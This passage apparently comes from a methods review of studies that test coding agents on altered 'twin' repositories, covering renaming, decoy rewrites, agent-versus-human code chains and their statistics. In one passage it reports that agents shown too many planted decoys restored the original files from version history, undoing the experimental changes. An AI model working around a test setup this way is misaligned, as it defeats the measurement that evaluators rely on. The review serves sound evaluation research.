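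Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, kept the tasks and changed what the agent sees. They made four kinds of change:

- paraphrase the issue
- rename the project's files, classes and functions
- reorder the definitions within a file
- rewrite the code near the bug so that it looks different but does the same thing

Each word is renamed the same way across the repository, so if "Query" becomes "Ledger" and "Set" becomes "Suite", the class `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. A translator between the agent and the real repository changes the names in the agent's commands back to the originals and the names in the output to the new ones. The researchers kept a reordered or rewritten version of the code only if the bug was still there and the tests that had passed before still passed.

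| Model | Original | Renaming only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not run | 42.3% |

(The Gemini row covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its larger drop isn't comparable with the others.)

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. Paraphrasing the issue didn't lower scores for two models and lowered the third's by 2 points, while reordering or rewriting code lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points. The agents also took many more actions in altered repositories. On one Django task, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the altered one, but submitted the same patch both times.

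Since the tasks are the same, the difficulty of the underlying bugs can't explain the drop. But the drop doesn't necessarily measure memorization, because the original names also help explain the code. A programmer can infer from the name `QuerySet` that the class involves queries, while `LedgerSuite` suggests something unrelated. A competent developer who had never heard of Django would probably also be slower in the renamed version.

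Chen and colleagues address this with 110 tasks that GPT-5.4-mini can't have seen because they were created after its release. The model resolved 17.27% of them both with and without the changes. If the changes simply made code harder to understand, the resolve rate should have fallen on these tasks too.

This is the right control, but it's too small to support a strong conclusion. A rate of 17.27% is only 19 solved tasks. The same model lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and a similar loss here would be fewer than five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The changes also raised the model's input tokens on the new tasks by 22%, so they did make the work harder in some way. The new tasks are also much harder for this model than the old ones, so task difficulty again confounds the comparison, which the design was meant to prevent. Comparing old and new tasks with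 similar resolve rates in the original code would help.

Rewriting code can lower an agent's performance even when the familiar names stay in place. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied random combinations of 14 transformations. Some are changes a developer might make, such as swapping the two branches of an if statement. Others are odd, such as adding a method that never runs and naming it after a method in the issue, so that a text search finds a decoy.

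The experiment covered four models in two scaffolds on 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, with repeated runs on both the original and the altered code. Each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark gives one comparison, for a total of 16. The resolve rate fell by up to 6.7 points on the altered code, and the drop was statistically significant in six comparisons. At the usual 5% level, about one would be significant by chance. A few tasks account for most of the effect.

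These transformations mostly keep the project's layout and public names, so an agent could still use what it remembers about them. The drops therefore look more like sensitivity to strange code than reliance on memory. Some of the drop that Chen and colleagues found may have the same cause, but measuring how much would require a larger set of unseen tasks.

Both teams relied on tests to confirm that the rewritten code behaves the same. Mahmud and colleagues applied every transformation wherever it fitted in three projects with about 43,000 tests, and no test outcome changed. When a variant contained too many planted decoys, the agents often noticed and restored the original files from the version history, so the researchers had to limit how many files received decoys. Anyone who builds twin repositories should remove the old version from the history, because an agent may restore it.

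### Building on human code or agent code

In the designs so far, the researcher changes the code directly. The researcher can also have different authors write the code, then give both versions the same follow-up task. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used these two-step chains in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* to test whether agents do worse when they build on code that an agent wrote.

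They started from ordinary benchmark tasks and built each chain as follows:

1. Delete the bodies of the functions that matter to the task, leaving only their names and parameters.
2. Have an agent write them again from a description that a language model generated.
3. Keep the result only if it passes all the tests that passed before and still fails the tests for the original bug.
4. Have the same agent fix the original bug, once in the human version of the code and once in the agent's version.

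The model, the scaffold (SWE-agent), the issue and the tests are the same in both conditions. The table gives the resolve rate on agent code minus the rate on human code, in percentage points, for the tasks that all four models could attempt.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
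| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

An abstract of the work for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, gives drops of 1.0 to 13.0 points and calls the effect consistent. The full results are more mixed, with no drop in four of the 16 cells. (The FeatBench row has only 16 tasks, so one task is worth 6 points.)

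The models and benchmarks together produced 454 discordant pairs. In about 292 the agent succeeded only on the human code, and in 162 only on its own code. McNemar's test gives z = 130/√454 = 6.1, which overstates the evidence because the four models attempted many of the same tasks. But even if their results on each task were perfectly correlated, so that four pairs carried the information of one, z would still be about 3. The average gap of about 5 points is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

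It's less clear that maintainability explains the gap. Differences in complexity and length between the two versions didn't predict which one would lead to success. But when the agent's version checked its inputs or handled errors differently from the human one, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). So some of these twins behave differently in ways the existing tests don't detect. A language model that judged the failures attributed about a fifth of them to such a difference.

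Patel and colleagues also don't rule out memorization as a rival explanation. The human code is the public version, so the models may have been trained on both it and its fix. A memorized fix fits the human code better than the agent's replacement, however maintainable that replacement is. Repeating the experiment on tasks created after the models were trained would test this.

The selection in step 3 could bias the result in either direction. It removes the agent's worst code, the versions that broke existing tests, which hides some of the harm. It also removes versions good enough that they happened to fix the bug, which exaggerates the harm. On SWE-bench Verified, only 186 to 233 of the 441 eligible tasks remained, depending on the model.

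### Cost and realism compared with matching

Twin repositories need new runs, while matching can often use existing results. Schmitt and colleagues put a typical agent task at three to four million tokens, so Sonar's 660 runs probably used more than two billion. Researchers also have to build the twins, check that they behave alike, and write tasks and tests that work on both.

In return, each task provides more information. Of roughly 2,560 pairs in the two-step chains, 18% were discordant, compared with 43% in the invented example with different tasks. At these rates, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 130 tasks to detect a 10-point difference, instead of about 330 pairs of different tasks, and the tasks within those pairs would still differ somewhat in difficulty.

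The gain is smaller if the tasks come from only a few repositories. Sonar's 33 tasks depend on six cleanups, and cleanups can differ a great deal, as BCEL and Genie show. A seventh pair of repositories would probably support a claim about clean code in general better than ten more tasks on the existing six.

Automated rewriting takes less work and can be applied to hundreds of existing tasks, but it covers only properties that a program can change safely, such as names and the order of definitions. No simple transformation can tangle a clean architecture the way ten years of hurried changes do. An agent told to make code worse may not reproduce that kind of mess either. Matched natural tasks do include code that became tangled this way, but their projects also changed in other ways over the same years.

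A project's history might supply more realistic matched pairs. The commits before and after a refactoring are two versions of the same program, and developers made the change for reasons unrelated to the experiment. A researcher could give an agent the same new request in both versions, provided that the refactoring didn't change the program's behavior and that the hidden tests run on both. The sample would favor code that someone thought worth cleaning up, but maintainers are also likely to ask about that code.
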